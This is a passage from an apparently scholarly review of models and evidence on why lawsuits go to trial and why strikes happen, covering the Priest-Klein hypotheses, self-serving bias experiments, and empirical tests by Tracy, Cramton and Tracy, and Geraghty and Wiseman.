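### Five hypotheses

Priest and Klein argued from graphs and simulations without proving their results, and later writers have disagreed about what they meant. Klerman and Lee distinguish five hypotheses in Priest and Klein's paper.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Status |
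|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | The disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes | Proved in 2016 |
| Fifty-percent limit | As both sides' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% | Proved in 2016 |
| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True if estimates are very accurate, otherwise only sometimes |
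| Asymmetric stakes | Plaintiffs win more than half of trials if they have more at stake than defendants, and less than half if they have less | Proved in 2016, for increasingly accurate estimates |
| No inferences | The win rate at trial reveals nothing about the law or the people who apply it | Shown to be generally false in 2014 |

*The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) proves that these results hold for almost any mix of disputes without gaps or sudden jumps, because any such mix looks nearly flat in a narrow enough band around the legal standard. Gelbach points out that Priest and Klein's litigants mistakenly estimate their odds without considering how common different kinds of case are. A plaintiff who thinks the car was doing 45 on a road where hardly anyone exceeds 35 should suspect that the estimate is too high. Lee and Klerman prove the same results for litigants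 who correct this mistake.

The fifty-percent bias can fail when the overall win rate is already close to half. If the limit in the example were 41 mph, plaintiffs would win 51% of all disputes. But fast cars would still outnumber slow ones near the limit, so with a *σ* of 4, selection would move the plaintiffs' win rate further from 50%, to about 57% of trials.

Stakes are unequal if, for example, the defendant is a doctor who would lose patients as well as damages. Suppose losing costs the defendant 150 while the plaintiff still gains 100, and return to the case where *σ* is 4 and each side's estimate is off by 2 mph. If the true speed was 32, the plaintiff wants at least 74 and the defendant will pay up to 85, so they settle. If it was 28, the plaintiff wants at least 40 and the defendant will pay only 34, so they go to trial and the defendant wins. With equal stakes, both cases would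 have gone to trial and the plaintiff would have won the first. Because that case now settles, the court's records show only the defendant's victory.

The no-inferences hypothesis is the one that matters most to researchers who study verdicts. Priest and Klein argued that if a legislature lowers the speed limit, drivers and victims will take the new limit into account when they bargain, so the band of contested cases will move with it and plaintiffs will still win about half of the trials. This is true only if estimates are almost perfect. Otherwise, selection hides only part of the change in the law. In the numerical example, lowering the limit from 30 to 25 raises the win rate at trial from 69% to 83% when *σ* is 4, and from 55% to 60% when *σ* is 1.

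Priest and Klein took the settlement rate to be 99%, so they believed that real estimates were nearly perfect. They also put the threshold at one third, the share of the winnings that American plaintiffs' lawyers commonly charge. Klerman and Lee point out that a plaintiff who pays this fee owes a third whether or not the case settles, so the fee adds nothing to the difference between *C* and *S*. The one-third threshold also leaves out the defendant's costs.

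Gelbach is less confident than Klerman and Lee that researchers can learn about the law from win rates. A change in the law brings some disputes to trial that would have settled and settles others that would have been tried, and the cases added may be weaker than the cases removed. Klerman and Lee's result rules out a misleading fall in the win rate only if the mix of disputes has a certain mathematical shape. The normal distribution has that shape, but Student's *t* distribution does not, even when the two curves look almost identical on a graph. Lee and Klerman themselves report that if litigants allow for the mix of disputes and make very small errors, a law that favours plaintiffs can lower their win rate. The direction in which the win rate moves is therefore some evidence about the law, but not proof.

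### Would they settle whenever they could?

When the Landes-Posner-Gould condition holds, no settlement looks acceptable to both sides, so the dispute must go to trial. Priest and Klein also assume the converse, that the parties will settle whenever a mutually acceptable settlement exists. Landes made the same assumption explicitly, after admitting that the cost of haggling could prevent some worthwhile settlements.

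This assumption seems to conflict with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, but Lee and Klerman reply that the theorem applies only when the two sides' values are independent. Two litigants are estimating the same event, so a plaintiff with a high estimate probably faces a defendant with a high one. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showed in 1992 that when values are related in this way, a procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. It may need a third party who pays out in some cases, collects in others and breaks even on average. Their result resolves the conflict with the theorem, but litigants do not normally have such a third party, so it is weak evidence that they settle whenever they can.

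A related objection is that Priest and Klein's litigants never talk to each other. If the driver estimated 28 mph but learned that the plaintiff had honestly estimated 34, the driver should raise the estimate. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's estimates cannot keep disagreeing, so on this argument a frank conversation would settle every case.

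Whether the argument works depends on why the parties disagree, and Lee and Klerman describe two possibilities. The parties may have started with the same beliefs and since seen different evidence. Each side's estimate is then private information, and a frank conversation would help, but each has a motive to mislead the other. Or they may have held different beliefs from the start, perhaps about how seriously courts take speeding. Each may know exactly what the other thinks and consider it wrong. Aumann's theorem does not apply to them because they started with different beliefs, and the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply because they have nothing left to conceal.

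Lee and Klerman find that the two versions give very similar results on which cases reach trial. The versions differ a great deal, however, on how to prevent trials. If the parties have seen different evidence, exchanging it should bring their estimates together. Gelbach notes that sharing information will not change their estimates if they know the same facts but draw different conclusions.

Priest and Klein also assume that plaintiffs would go to trial even with almost no chance of winning. A plaintiff who thinks the car was doing 18 mph would spend 10 on a trial and expect to win almost nothing, so the driver could safely refuse to pay and wait for the plaintiff to drop the claim. Klerman and colleagues let plaintiffs drop such claims in the model and still find that close cases are the most likely to go to trial.

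### Other models, other win rates

Models in which only one side has private information raise a more damaging objection to the fifty-percent prediction. Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, shows this with a simple version of Bebchuk's screening model. Suppose half of all defendants have a 20% chance of losing at trial, the other half have a 70% chance, and only the defendants know which group they are in. If the award is 100 and each side's trial costs are 10, the plaintiff's best demand is 80. Defendants with weak cases pay, the others refuse and go to trial, and plaintiffs win 20% of the trials. If the two chances are 45% and 90% instead, plaintiffs win 45% of the trials. With other numbers, plaintiffs can win any share of trials, and the share of settled cases they would have won can also be almost anything.

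*Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Hylton, 1993) predicts from this that plaintiffs will win less than half of trials in areas of law where defendants are better informed, more than half where plaintiffs are, and about half where neither has the advantage. In the model in *An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation* (Hylton, 2000), defendants know whether they took proper care and plaintiffs do not. Careless defendants settle more often, so careful ones are overrepresented at trial. If everybody took care, or nobody did, there would be no trials, because plaintiffs would know whether the defendant had taken care.

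These results refute the idea that selection always pulls the win rate towards half. They also conflict with Priest and Klein's account of the kind of case that reaches trial, because the cases that an informed party is most likely to win need not be close. They don't refute the fifty-percent limit, which applies as both sides' errors shrink to nothing, because in Shavell's and Hylton's models the uninformed side stays uninformed.

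Klerman and colleagues' model of overlapping knowledge combines the two approaches. The two sides form estimates like those in Priest and Klein's model, but they bargain under definite rules, such as the exchange of sealed offers described earlier. If the two sides have equal costs and bargain equally hard, close cases go to trial, and under some further assumptions plaintiffs win half of them. If one side bargains harder, the plaintiffs' win rate can be far from half.

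Klerman and Lee review the debate and conclude that the fifty-percent limit, Priest and Klein's most famous result, remains valid under sealed offers and under a single final offer, given reasonable assumptions. The result therefore does not depend on assuming that people settle whenever they can. Away from the limit, however, the win rate varies with the bargaining rules. The prediction that close cases go to trial holds under more of these rules than the prediction about who wins.

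### Can verdicts tell the two views apart?

*Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* (Waldfogel, 1998) compares what the two views predict as trials become rarer. If trials result from chance differences between the two sides' estimates, the plaintiffs' win rate should move towards 50%. If informed parties go to trial only when they expect to win, it should move towards 0% or 100%, depending on who is informed. A researcher could then test the two views by comparing kinds of lawsuit that go to trial at different rates.

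Gelbach doubts that such comparisons can settle the matter. He proves that a researcher can rewrite any standard model of litigation, even one in which the defendant has private information, as a version of Priest and Klein's, as long as costs and stakes can vary from case to case. The rewritten model produces the same trials and verdicts. The models' predictions differ because of extra assumptions about how beliefs, costs and stakes are distributed across disputes, and researchers can seldom check those assumptions.

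He also shows that accurate estimates do not guarantee that plaintiffs win about half of trials. Suppose that in 98 disputes out of 100, both sides know who would win. In one of the remaining two, each side is sure that it would win, and in the other, each is sure that it would lose. Only the dispute in which both sides expect to win goes to trial. If the plaintiff is the mistaken one in nine out of ten such disputes, plaintiffs win 10% of trials, and they still win 10% if greater accuracy makes such disputes a hundred times rarer. Priest and Klein get 50% because in their model the mistakes near the legal standard are evenly balanced between the two sides.

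Much better data would not necessarily help. Suppose a researcher knows the stakes, the costs of trying and settling each case, the share of disputes that go to trial and the share of trials that plaintiffs win. If 10% of disputes go to trial and the stakes are equal, Gelbach calculates that the researcher could reject the Landes-Posner-Gould condition only if the extra cost of trying a case rather than settling it were at least 90% of the amount in dispute. Even then, the researcher would have to assume that each side's estimates are right on average. With costs that high, only litigants who were each almost certain of winning would go to trial, and that cannot happen very often if their estimates are right on average. Few lawsuits cost that much relative to the amount in dispute, so the test would rarely reject the condition even if it were false.

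## The third view: disputes can arise when every fact is known

In Priest and Klein's model, litigants make random errors, which favour neither side on average. If plaintiffs instead usually expect too much and defendants usually expect to pay too little, more cases will go to trial, even when both sides have the same evidence. Court records can't show whether litigants have these biases, but an experimenter can give two people the same case file and ask them what they expect.

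### One file, two predictions

*Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and colleagues, 1993) began a series of such experiments with a case based on a real lawsuit in Texas. A motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Students played the two sides and read the same 27 pages of testimony and reports. The researchers had given the file to a judge, who awarded $30,560, but they did not tell the students this figure.

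Before bargaining, each student privately predicted the award and named a fair settlement. A prediction close to the judge's figure earned a bonus, which discouraged exaggeration. The two then had 30 minutes to settle and exchanged sealed offers every five minutes. If the offers overlapped, they settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. If the sixth exchange failed, the judge's award applied.

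Each student knew that the other had the same file. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that, across the series, plaintiffs' predictions were still almost twice as high as defendants' on average. Pairs whose predictions were far apart were also much more likely to end up in a costly dispute. Psychologists call this tendency to read ambiguous evidence in one's own favour self-serving bias.

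A combative student might both predict a high award and bargain hard, so the link between predictions and failure to settle does not prove that the bias causes breakdowns. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, addressed this problem by varying when students learned their roles. Some knew their roles from the start, while others learned them just before bargaining, after they had read the file and made their predictions. Landeo (2014), reviewing the results in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that students who knew their roles from the start disagreed more about the award and about what was fair, took longer to settle and failed to settle more often. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, adds that the timing no longer seems to matter once the analysis allows for differences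 in the students' perceptions. This suggests that the timing affected bargaining by changing what the students believed.

The 1997 experiment tested a way to remove the bias from people who already knew their roles. It used 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards their grades. In 23 pairs, both students read a warning that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

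| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average rounds of offers | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The list made students think about facts they already had and gave them no new ones. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents and thought themselves immune.

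Different predictions do not explain all of these results. The predictions of the ten pairs that failed to settle were $41,800 apart on average, against $6,562 for the pairs that settled. But never settling cost a pair $50,000 in fees, so by the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, two people $41,800 apart should have settled in the first round. Once they had refused each other's first offers, settling could save only $40,000 in fees, and no settlement suited both. Something else must explain the first refusal, perhaps the hope of a better bargain or a view about fairness. Among the pairs who listed their weaknesses, the remaining gap between predictions had no relation to how long they took to settle, so the list may have done more than bring the predictions together.

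Practising lawyers, like students, overestimate what they will achieve. UCI News describes a survey of 481 American lawyers whose cases were due for trial in six to twelve months. In 44% of the cases, the outcome fell short of the minimum goal the lawyer had set. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because a case is more likely to be heading for trial if one of the lawyers is too hopeful about it. Lawyers could be right on average across all their cases and still be too optimistic about the ones heading for trial.

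### More facts to choose from

More evidence may not help people agree if they read it selectively. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) tested this with 90 pairs who bargained over a salary on behalf of a teachers' union and a school board. Everyone could see what each salary was worth to both sides and what each day of a strike would cost them. Only four pairs avoided a strike. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides had disagreed more, before bargaining, about what salary was fair.

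Some pairs also received background information, such as cuts in funding and new benefits for teachers, which a separate group had judged to favour neither side. Teachers who read it thought a salary of $25,273 was fair, compared with $25,122 for teachers who did not. Of the pairs with the background, 22% settled at the obvious midpoint, $25,000, compared with 43% of those without it. Afterwards, participants remembered more of the facts that helped their own side. Thompson and Loewenstein conclude that more information can inflame a dispute. This conclusion goes further than their data, because the background had no direct effect on how long strikes lasted.

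Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, looked for the same bias in real contract talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where both sides compare their district's salaries with those in similar districts. They surveyed union heads and school board presidents about which districts they considered comparable, and combined the answers with negotiation records. They expected unions to list better-paid districts than boards did, and more strikes where the two lists differed more in salary. The data supported both predictions.

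Teacher salaries in neighbouring districts are hardly secret, so this is good evidence that people can disagree without hidden facts. It is less clear that the disagreement caused the strikes. Autor notes that the study was not an experiment, that respondents may have answered strategically, and that a third factor may have caused both the lists and the strikes. For example, where salaries vary widely across neighbouring districts, each side has more favourable comparisons to choose from, but the union may also find it harder to judge what the board can afford. The private-information view could then explain the strikes, and the lists would only reflect the variation in salaries.

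Private-information theorists can also accept that the bias exists and add it to their own models. Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino added it to Bebchuk's model in 2002, and Landeo reports that the bias made trials more likely. In the earlier example, the defendant's chance of losing lies between 0.30 and 0.70, damages are 100 and each side's trial costs are 10. If every defendant underestimates its chance of losing by five percentage points, the plaintiff's best demand is still 60, but the cutoff rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the share of cases that go to trial rises from 50% to 62.5%.

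If the plaintiff could see the defendant's true chance of losing, all of these cases would settle, because an error of 0.05 is well below the threshold of 0.2. Disclosure therefore works when the bias is modest. If the two sides' errors add up to more than 0.2, they will go to trial even when both know every fact, and listing the weaknesses in their own cases would help them more than seeing more documents.

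### Refusing an unequal deal

People may also turn down a deal that would make them better off because the other side would gain much more. Suppose an agreement creates a surplus of 100, and one side proposes a division that the other can only accept or refuse. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive amount. Now suppose the responder also dislikes getting less than the proposer, and counts each unit of the gap as a loss of half a unit. An offer of 20 leaves 80 for the proposer, a gap of 60, so accepting is worth 20 − 30 = −10, and the responder refuses. The lowest acceptable offer is 25.

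If the same person believes the surplus is only 40, an offer of 20 looks like an equal split, and they accept it. Telling them the true surplus would turn an agreement into a breakdown. The private-information view predicts the opposite when an uninformed party learns the other side's payoff.

A proposer who knew all this would offer at least 25, so the argument so far doesn't explain why bargaining breaks down. In *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, Kohnz (2006) models people who dislike inequality and whose sense of fairness favours themselves. Kohnz attributes breakdowns to naive proposers, who make offers that seem fair to them without realising that the other side has a different idea of fairness.

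People in different positions can easily form different ideas of what is fair. In a 1979 study by David Messick and Keith Sentis, participants imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. On average, they thought fair pay for the ten hours was $35.24 if they had done the work themselves and $30.29 if the other person had. If a union will accept no less than 55 out of 100 and the firm will pay no more than 50, because each thinks a worse deal would be unfair, they will not agree, even though both would make money from a deal.

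A private-information theorist can answer that attitudes to fairness are themselves private information. On this account, a dislike of inequality changes a person's reservation value, and bargaining breaks down because the other side doesn't know that value. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the practical advice, because the proposer now needs to learn which offers the other side would find insulting. Opening a prosperous firm's books to its workers would prevent a strike in the screening model, but here it could start one by making the firm's offer look unfair.

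### The cost of a dispute

The joint-cost theory explains strikes without assuming that either side is biased or cares about fairness. Melvin Reder and George Neumann, and separately John Kennan, proposed it in 1980. A union and a firm that bargain year after year can agree in advance on rules for handling disputes, but making those rules takes time and money. If a rule costs 5 to negotiate and would prevent a dispute with a one-in-ten chance of happening, it is worth having only if the dispute would cost the two sides more than 50 in total. They therefore make rules for the most expensive disputes and go without rules for the cheaper ones. Strikes are still mistakes in this theory, but they are less common where they would cost the two sides more.

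In this theory only the total cost of a strike matters, because a side that would lose more from one can make a more generous offer. Strikes should therefore be more common when a firm has full warehouses or when workers can find other jobs during a strike. In an interview with Stanford News (2023), the economist John Pencavel said that strikes do tend to be more frequent and longer when strikers can find temporary work. Other tests have given mixed results.

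Pantsios and Polachek (2017), in *How Asymmetrically Increasing Joint Strike Costs Need Not Lead to Fewer Strikes*, offer a reason for the mixed results. In their model each side can hold out or concede, and a strike happens only if both hold out. If a strike becomes more expensive for the union, the union concedes more often. The firm then has more to gain by holding out, and its chance of holding out may rise by more than the union's falls. If so, strikes become more common even though their total cost has risen. The game arises only because each side has misjudged how much the other will concede. With perfect information they would agree on a wage at once, so in this version better information does prevent strikes.

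The original joint-cost theory instead predicts that information will have little effect if it leaves the cost of a dispute unchanged, unless it makes the rules easier to negotiate or helps the parties avoid mistakes. But costs matter in private-information models too. In the Bebchuk examples, doubling the joint costs of a trial from 20 to 40 eliminated trials. A finding that expensive disputes are rarer therefore does not favour one theory over the other.

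### Leaders who cannot sell the deal

Ashenfelter and Johnson's model has three parties: the firm, the union's leaders and its members. The leaders know roughly what the firm will pay, but the members expect more. If the leaders sign for less than the members expect, they may split the union and lose their positions. So they call a strike that they know is against the members' interests, and at least appear to be fighting management. Lost pay and the firm's resistance gradually lower the members' expectations until the leaders can safely sign.

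The firm knows how fast expectations fall and chooses between paying more now and waiting. Suppose a contract would last 100 weeks, the weekly wage bill is 100 and the firm has 30 a week left after paying it. The workers first demand a 10% rise, then lower their demand by a quarter of a percentage point for each week of the strike. If the firm gives in at once, it earns 20 a week for 100 weeks, or 2,000. If it waits ten weeks, it earns 22.5 a week for 90 weeks, or 2,025, and no other length of strike is more profitable. The workers win a 7.5% rise but receive 9,675 over the 100 weeks, less than the 10,000 they would have received with no strike and no rise. If the firm had 40 a week left instead of 30, it would grant the 10% immediately.

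Giving the firm more information would change nothing in this example, because it already knows how the members will behave. Giving the members information would help only if they believed it, and leaders who told them the truth might seem to be on the employer's side. Cramton and Tracy reply that the leaders have private information that the members lack. In this explanation there are still three parties, but the members have a reason not to believe their leaders instead of following a fixed rule. It also implies that showing the firm's accounts to union negotiators might not prevent a strike if the members still had to take the negotiators' word for what they saw.

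### Fighting over future power

Chun and colleagues question whether firms keep enough secret to explain strikes. A struggling firm could show the union its accounts. Once the poorest firms had done so, the next poorest would have to do the same to avoid looking richer than they were, and so on until few secrets remained. Chun and colleagues accept that accounts do not reveal everything a firm could afford, but they suggest that a union can learn a good deal from members who see the business every day.

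Their own model has no secrets. A union and a firm bargain over one contract after another, and before each one both spend money preparing for a possible strike. Neither can promise to stop preparing, because the other could not check. If the union loses a strike, it collapses, and neither side has to spend money on preparation again. Let *C* be the cost of a strike to each side, *e* their combined spending on preparation for each contract, *λ* the union's chance of winning and *δ* the value today of a unit of money at the next contract. The two sides strike if

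2*C* < (1 − *λ*) × *δe*/(1 − *δ*).

The left side is the joint cost of a strike. The right side is the chance that the union loses, multiplied by the present value of all the preparation that its defeat would save.

Suppose a strike costs each side 10, preparation costs a total of 4 per contract, and the union wins 60% of the time. If *δ* is 0.9, a strike's expected saving in future preparation costs is 14.4, less than the joint strike cost of 20, so they settle. If *δ* is 0.95, the saving is 30.4 and they strike. Parties that care more about the future are therefore more likely to fight. The firm would need a large share of the surplus to give up its chance of getting rid of the union, and the union does better by striking than by accepting the rest.

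More information cannot prevent this strike, since both sides already know everything. The strike is also not strictly a breakdown, because no enforceable agreement would leave both sides better off. Both would gain from a promise to stop preparing if someone could enforce it, so the remedy is a way to make binding commitments.

Raquel Fernandez and Jacob Glazer showed in 1991 that strikes can happen under complete information. In their model, the two sides take turns making offers, and after each refusal the union either strikes or keeps working at the old wage. The union can win a high wage if both sides expect it to strike whenever the firm rejects its offer, but the old wage stays in place if both expect it never to strike. A strike can continue because each side expects that conceding early would lead to the outcome it likes least. Chun and colleagues call this an important contribution,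 but they find the strategies hard to justify and point out that the model allows so many outcomes that it predicts almost nothing.

Some of the other explanations that Chun and colleagues review depend on private information. Hicks thought that a union might strike occasionally to keep its threat credible. In the one formal model of this idea that Chun and colleagues know of, a strike builds a reputation only because the employer is unsure whether the union is tough or merely pretending. Their own model of solidarity does not depend on this uncertainty. Workers in this model may value standing together enough to strike even if they don't expect the strike to raise their wages, and learning more about the firm's profits would not necessarily change their minds.

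Pantsios and Polachek accept Fernandez and Glazer's proof that strikes can happen without private information, but answer that most of the evidence, from several countries and from experiments, links strikes to private information. Chun and colleagues leave it to future research to test their models against strike records and to determine which cause matters most in which strikes.

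## Strikes: do they follow uncertainty, and do wages fall as they lengthen?

If strikes happen because the firm knows what wage it can afford and the union does not, they should be more common where the union knows less, and longer strikes should end in lower wages. Researchers can test the second prediction with only wages and strike dates, but the first requires a proxy for the union's uncertainty because strike records do not show what either side knew.

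### Share prices as a measure of uncertainty

Tracy (1986; journal version 1987), in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, used movements in a firm's share price to measure how uncertain unions were about its profits. A share price moves more when investors find profits hard to predict, because news surprises them more often, and Tracy assumed that unions would find the same firms hard to predict. The sample was 1,319 negotiations in American manufacturing between 1973 and 1977, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Strikes occurred in 15% of them and lasted 50 days on average.

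Share prices move partly on news about the whole economy. A firm is probably no better than a union at foreseeing such news, so a union would not strike to learn about it. Tracy therefore separated the volatility specific to each firm from the volatility it shared with the market. Suppose a firm's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market rises by 1% in a day and the shares rise by 2%, the market accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the rise and news about the firm for the remaining 0.8. Tracy measured firm-specific uncertainty as the standard deviation of this daily remainder over 250 trading days. The period ended six months before the old contract expired, to keep speculation about a strike out of the measure.

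The average firm had a standard deviation of 1.8%. At a firm with about 2.6%, one standard deviation above the sample average, a strike was 2.5 percentage points more likely. Strikes at such firms also lasted about eight days longer, though this estimate is less certain. Counting negotiations without a strike as zero days, the average negotiation lost about 7.5 days to strikes, and the extra uncertainty added 2.3 days. The same increase in economy-wide uncertainty raised the probability of a strike by only 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, and did not lengthen strikes.

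In this comparison, private information seems to matter more than shared uncertainty. But the contrast comes largely from differences between industries. When Tracy compared firms only with others in the same industry, the effect of firm-specific uncertainty fell to 1.8 points and that of economy-wide uncertainty rose to 1.4, so the two effects were similar.

### Disputes without strikes

Tracy's first study counted only strikes, which are a small minority of disputes. Cramton and Tracy collected data on 5,002 negotiations over large American contracts from 1970 to 1989. About 10% involved a strike, and another 47% involved only a holdout, in which work continued under the old contract. The median holdout lasted 32 days and the median strike 27. Cramton and Tracy use a broad definition of a holdout, counting any settlement more than one day after the contract expired, but with a six-day minimum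 the holdout share is still 40%.

Counting only strikes, and not holdouts, can make disputes seem to fall when they are rising. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the share of negotiations with a strike fell from 13% to 9%, while the share with a strike or a holdout rose from 52% to 62%. In 1987, 8% of negotiations had a strike and 75% had a dispute of either kind. Cramton and Tracy (1994), in *The Determinants of U.S. Labor Disputes*, calculate that changes in the number of disputes explain at most 14% of the yearly variation in strike frequency. The rest comes from unions switching between strikes and holdouts. A finding that inflation leads to more strikes may therefore explain only why unions choose strikes over holdouts, not why bargaining breaks down.

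Holdouts, however, cost much less than strikes. In Cramton and Tracy's model, as fitted to these data, a negotiation where the union relies on a strike threat loses an average of 0.45% of the contract's value, against 0.08% where it relies on a holdout. Only a fifth of unions rely on the strike threat, but they account for more than half of the total loss. Strike counts are therefore a somewhat better guide to the cost of bargaining breakdowns than to their frequency, which they measure poorly.

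The model predicts that unions will switch from holdouts to strikes when inflation has eroded the old wage. It predicts the same when other jobs are easy to find, because strikers can then earn money elsewhere. The evidence for the wage prediction is good up to 1981. When real wages had grown by 7.4 percentage points more (one standard deviation) under the previous contract, the share of disputes that became strikes was 6.9 percentage points lower. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Strikes made up a larger share of disputes when employment in the industry was above its trend, but a smaller share in states where employment was growing quickly.

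Cramton and Tracy's model also roughly reproduces how often disputes occur and how long they last. If the value of the workforce to the firm can be up to 7% above or below its average, the model predicts disputes in 52% of negotiations, with a typical length of 32 days. The actual figures are 57% and 37 days. This match is weaker support than it seems, because they chose the 7% to fit the length of disputes and the model always predicts a dispute rate between a half and three-quarters. The actual rate in utilities was 43%, which the model can produce only if starting a dispute has a fixed cost.

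### Weaker unions after 1981

Cramton and Tracy repeated the test of uncertainty on 1,212 negotiations at firms with share-price data, this time including holdouts. They also compared the period up to 1981 with the years after, when American unions were weaker. The table shows their results alongside Tracy's. Each effect is the change in the chance of a strike or dispute when firm-specific volatility is one standard deviation higher. The last column gives the size of the effect divided by its standard error. Economists usually treat a value of about 2 or more as unlikely to be due to chance.

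| Sample | Outcome | Effect (percentage points) | Effect ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracy, 1973–77 | Strike | +2.5 | 2.74 |
| Tracy, 1973–77, within industries | Strike | +1.8 | 1.95 |
| Cramton and Tracy, 1970–81 | Strike or holdout | +4.0 | 2.00 |
| Cramton and Tracy, 1982–89 | Strike or holdout | −2.9 | 1.23 |
| Cramton and Tracy, 1970–81 | Strike | +1.4 | 1.36 |
| Cramton and Tracy, 1982–89 | Strike | −0.1 | 0.05 |

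Uncertainty predicted disputes up to 1981, as the theory implies, but not afterwards. The difference between the two periods is about 7 points, or 2.3 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect of past wages also changed. Workers whose real wage had fallen were more likely to choose a strike up to 1981, but seemed less likely to do so afterwards.

Cramton and Tracy suggest that employers had become more willing to replace strikers permanently after the collapse of the air traffic controllers' union, PATCO, in 1981. A fall in real wages may then have been a sign that an employer was already forcing concessions on its workers and would replace them if they struck. A 1986 manual from the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, advised that staying on the job could sometimes work better than striking. But Cramton and Tracy had no data on replacement workers, and their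 suggestion explains only part of the change, because it only gives unions a reason to prefer holdouts to strikes. In their model, an uncertain union that is afraid to strike still holds out, so uncertainty should have kept predicting disputes of one kind or the other.

The 1980s results give reason to doubt that the older findings apply where unions are weak. But they don't show that private information had stopped mattering. Many firms were demanding concessions by then, and a volatile share price may have reflected problems that the union already largely knew about.

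### What else volatile shares could mean

The main weakness of all this work is that volatility measures how often news surprises investors, while the theory is about news that the firm had before the union did. Tracy acknowledges that the test works only if firms know some of the news in advance. If a volatile firm is as surprised as everyone else, the uncertainty is shared, and the private-information view gives no reason to expect a strike.

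The results also fit the view that the two sides estimate the same facts differently. When a firm's profits are hard to predict, a union and a manager can honestly disagree about them, even if both have read the same accounts. Separating out economy-wide news does not rule out this explanation, because uncertainty about a particular firm can come from disagreement over a new product as easily as from hidden sales figures. Share prices are available for only about 60% of the negotiations that Cramton and Tracy collected, so the tests leave out firms without traded shares.

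Uncertainty about inflation is a useful comparison because firms and unions both face it and neither has inside knowledge. In a 1988 study, Cynthia Gramm, Wallace Hendricks and Lawrence Kahn found more strikes when professional forecasters disagreed more about inflation. Cramton and Tracy instead estimated inflation uncertainty from past price changes and found no sign that it increased disputes in either period. The two measures are fairly closely correlated (0.71), so the conflicting results probably have more to do with the samples and the other variables in each study. This evidence leaves it unclear whether shared uncertainty causes strikes.

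### Bargaining second

One test avoids share prices by using the order in which firms bargain. Firms in the same industry tend to prosper and struggle together, so a union that bargains late can learn from contracts already signed. Kuhn and Gu (1999), in *Learning in Sequential Wage Negotiations*, argue that the most robust prediction of such learning is that firms and unions that bargain later will have fewer strikes than those that went first. They find considerable support for this in records of Canadian negotiations over many years.

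This is a useful check on Tracy's result because it relies on a different source of variation in what unions know. But the order of bargaining is not random. In *Under the Hood*, Savage and Gray (2025) describe how the Canadian union Unifor still bargains with the Detroit carmakers one after another, using the first contract as a pattern for the rest. Such a union may pick the firm where it expects to win most, and it has more reason to strike there because a good contract will raise wages at the other firms too. The later firms may have fewer strikes simply because they copy the first contract.

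### Evenly matched opponents in the 1880s

Geraghty and Wiseman tested whether strikes last longest when the two sides are evenly matched, as they should in a war of attrition. They used data on wage strikes in thirteen states from 1881 to 1886, taken from a federal survey that tried to list every strike in the United States. The survey recorded wages before and after each strike but not what the losing side had asked for. Geraghty and Wiseman could therefore measure the disputed amount only when workers won a rise or an employer imposed a cut, which left 1,108 of 2,113 strikes.

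Geraghty and Wiseman first estimated the workers' chance of winning from how much a strike would hurt each side. Workers won more often in spring and summer, when being out of work was easier to endure, and where unskilled jobs paid better. They won less often where unemployment was high. Geraghty and Wiseman then classed a strike as close if the workers' estimated chance of winning was between 40% and 60%. Close strikes lasted longer, as did strikes with a larger total wage bill in dispute.

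In the strike records, the side with lower costs tends to win, which also favours explanations based on private information over those based on complete information. In a war of attrition where both sides know each other's costs, the side with higher costs is more likely to win. Each side gives up at random, at a rate that makes the other just willing to continue, and a side with higher costs is willing to continue only if its opponent is more likely to give up on any given day.

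However, a close contest does not necessarily mean that either side had much private information. Two sides who each expected to win would also fight longest when they were evenly matched, even if optimism were the only cause. Geraghty and Wiseman's measure comes from their own equation and describes how hard the result was to predict afterwards using the survey, not what the miners or the mine owners believed at the time.

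Geraghty and Wiseman have more direct evidence against screening. Fewer than 9% of strikes from 1881 to 1885 ended in a compromise, although a union that lowers its demands step by step should often reach one. The daily wage fell by less than 0.14 cents for each extra day of strike. They calculate that the average firm would need more than 16 months of lower wages to recover the output it lost in one extra day.

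That calculation overstates the firm's loss in one respect, because a firm that stops production also stops paying wages and buying materials. If its profit was a tenth of the value of its output, it would recover the loss in under two months. The survey did not name the firms, so the output figures are averages for each industry and area, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. The rarity of compromise is better evidence for attrition than the slow fall in wages is.

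The best model may also depend on what the strike is about. *What Did Unions Do... An Analysis of Canadian Strike Data, 1901-14* compares several explanations of how long strikes lasted and finds that screening poorly explains strikes over anything other than wages. For strikes over several issues at once, the best explanation combines attrition with the tendency of strikes to come in waves. This makes sense if union recognition is harder to divide than pay.

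### Does a longer strike end in a lower wage?

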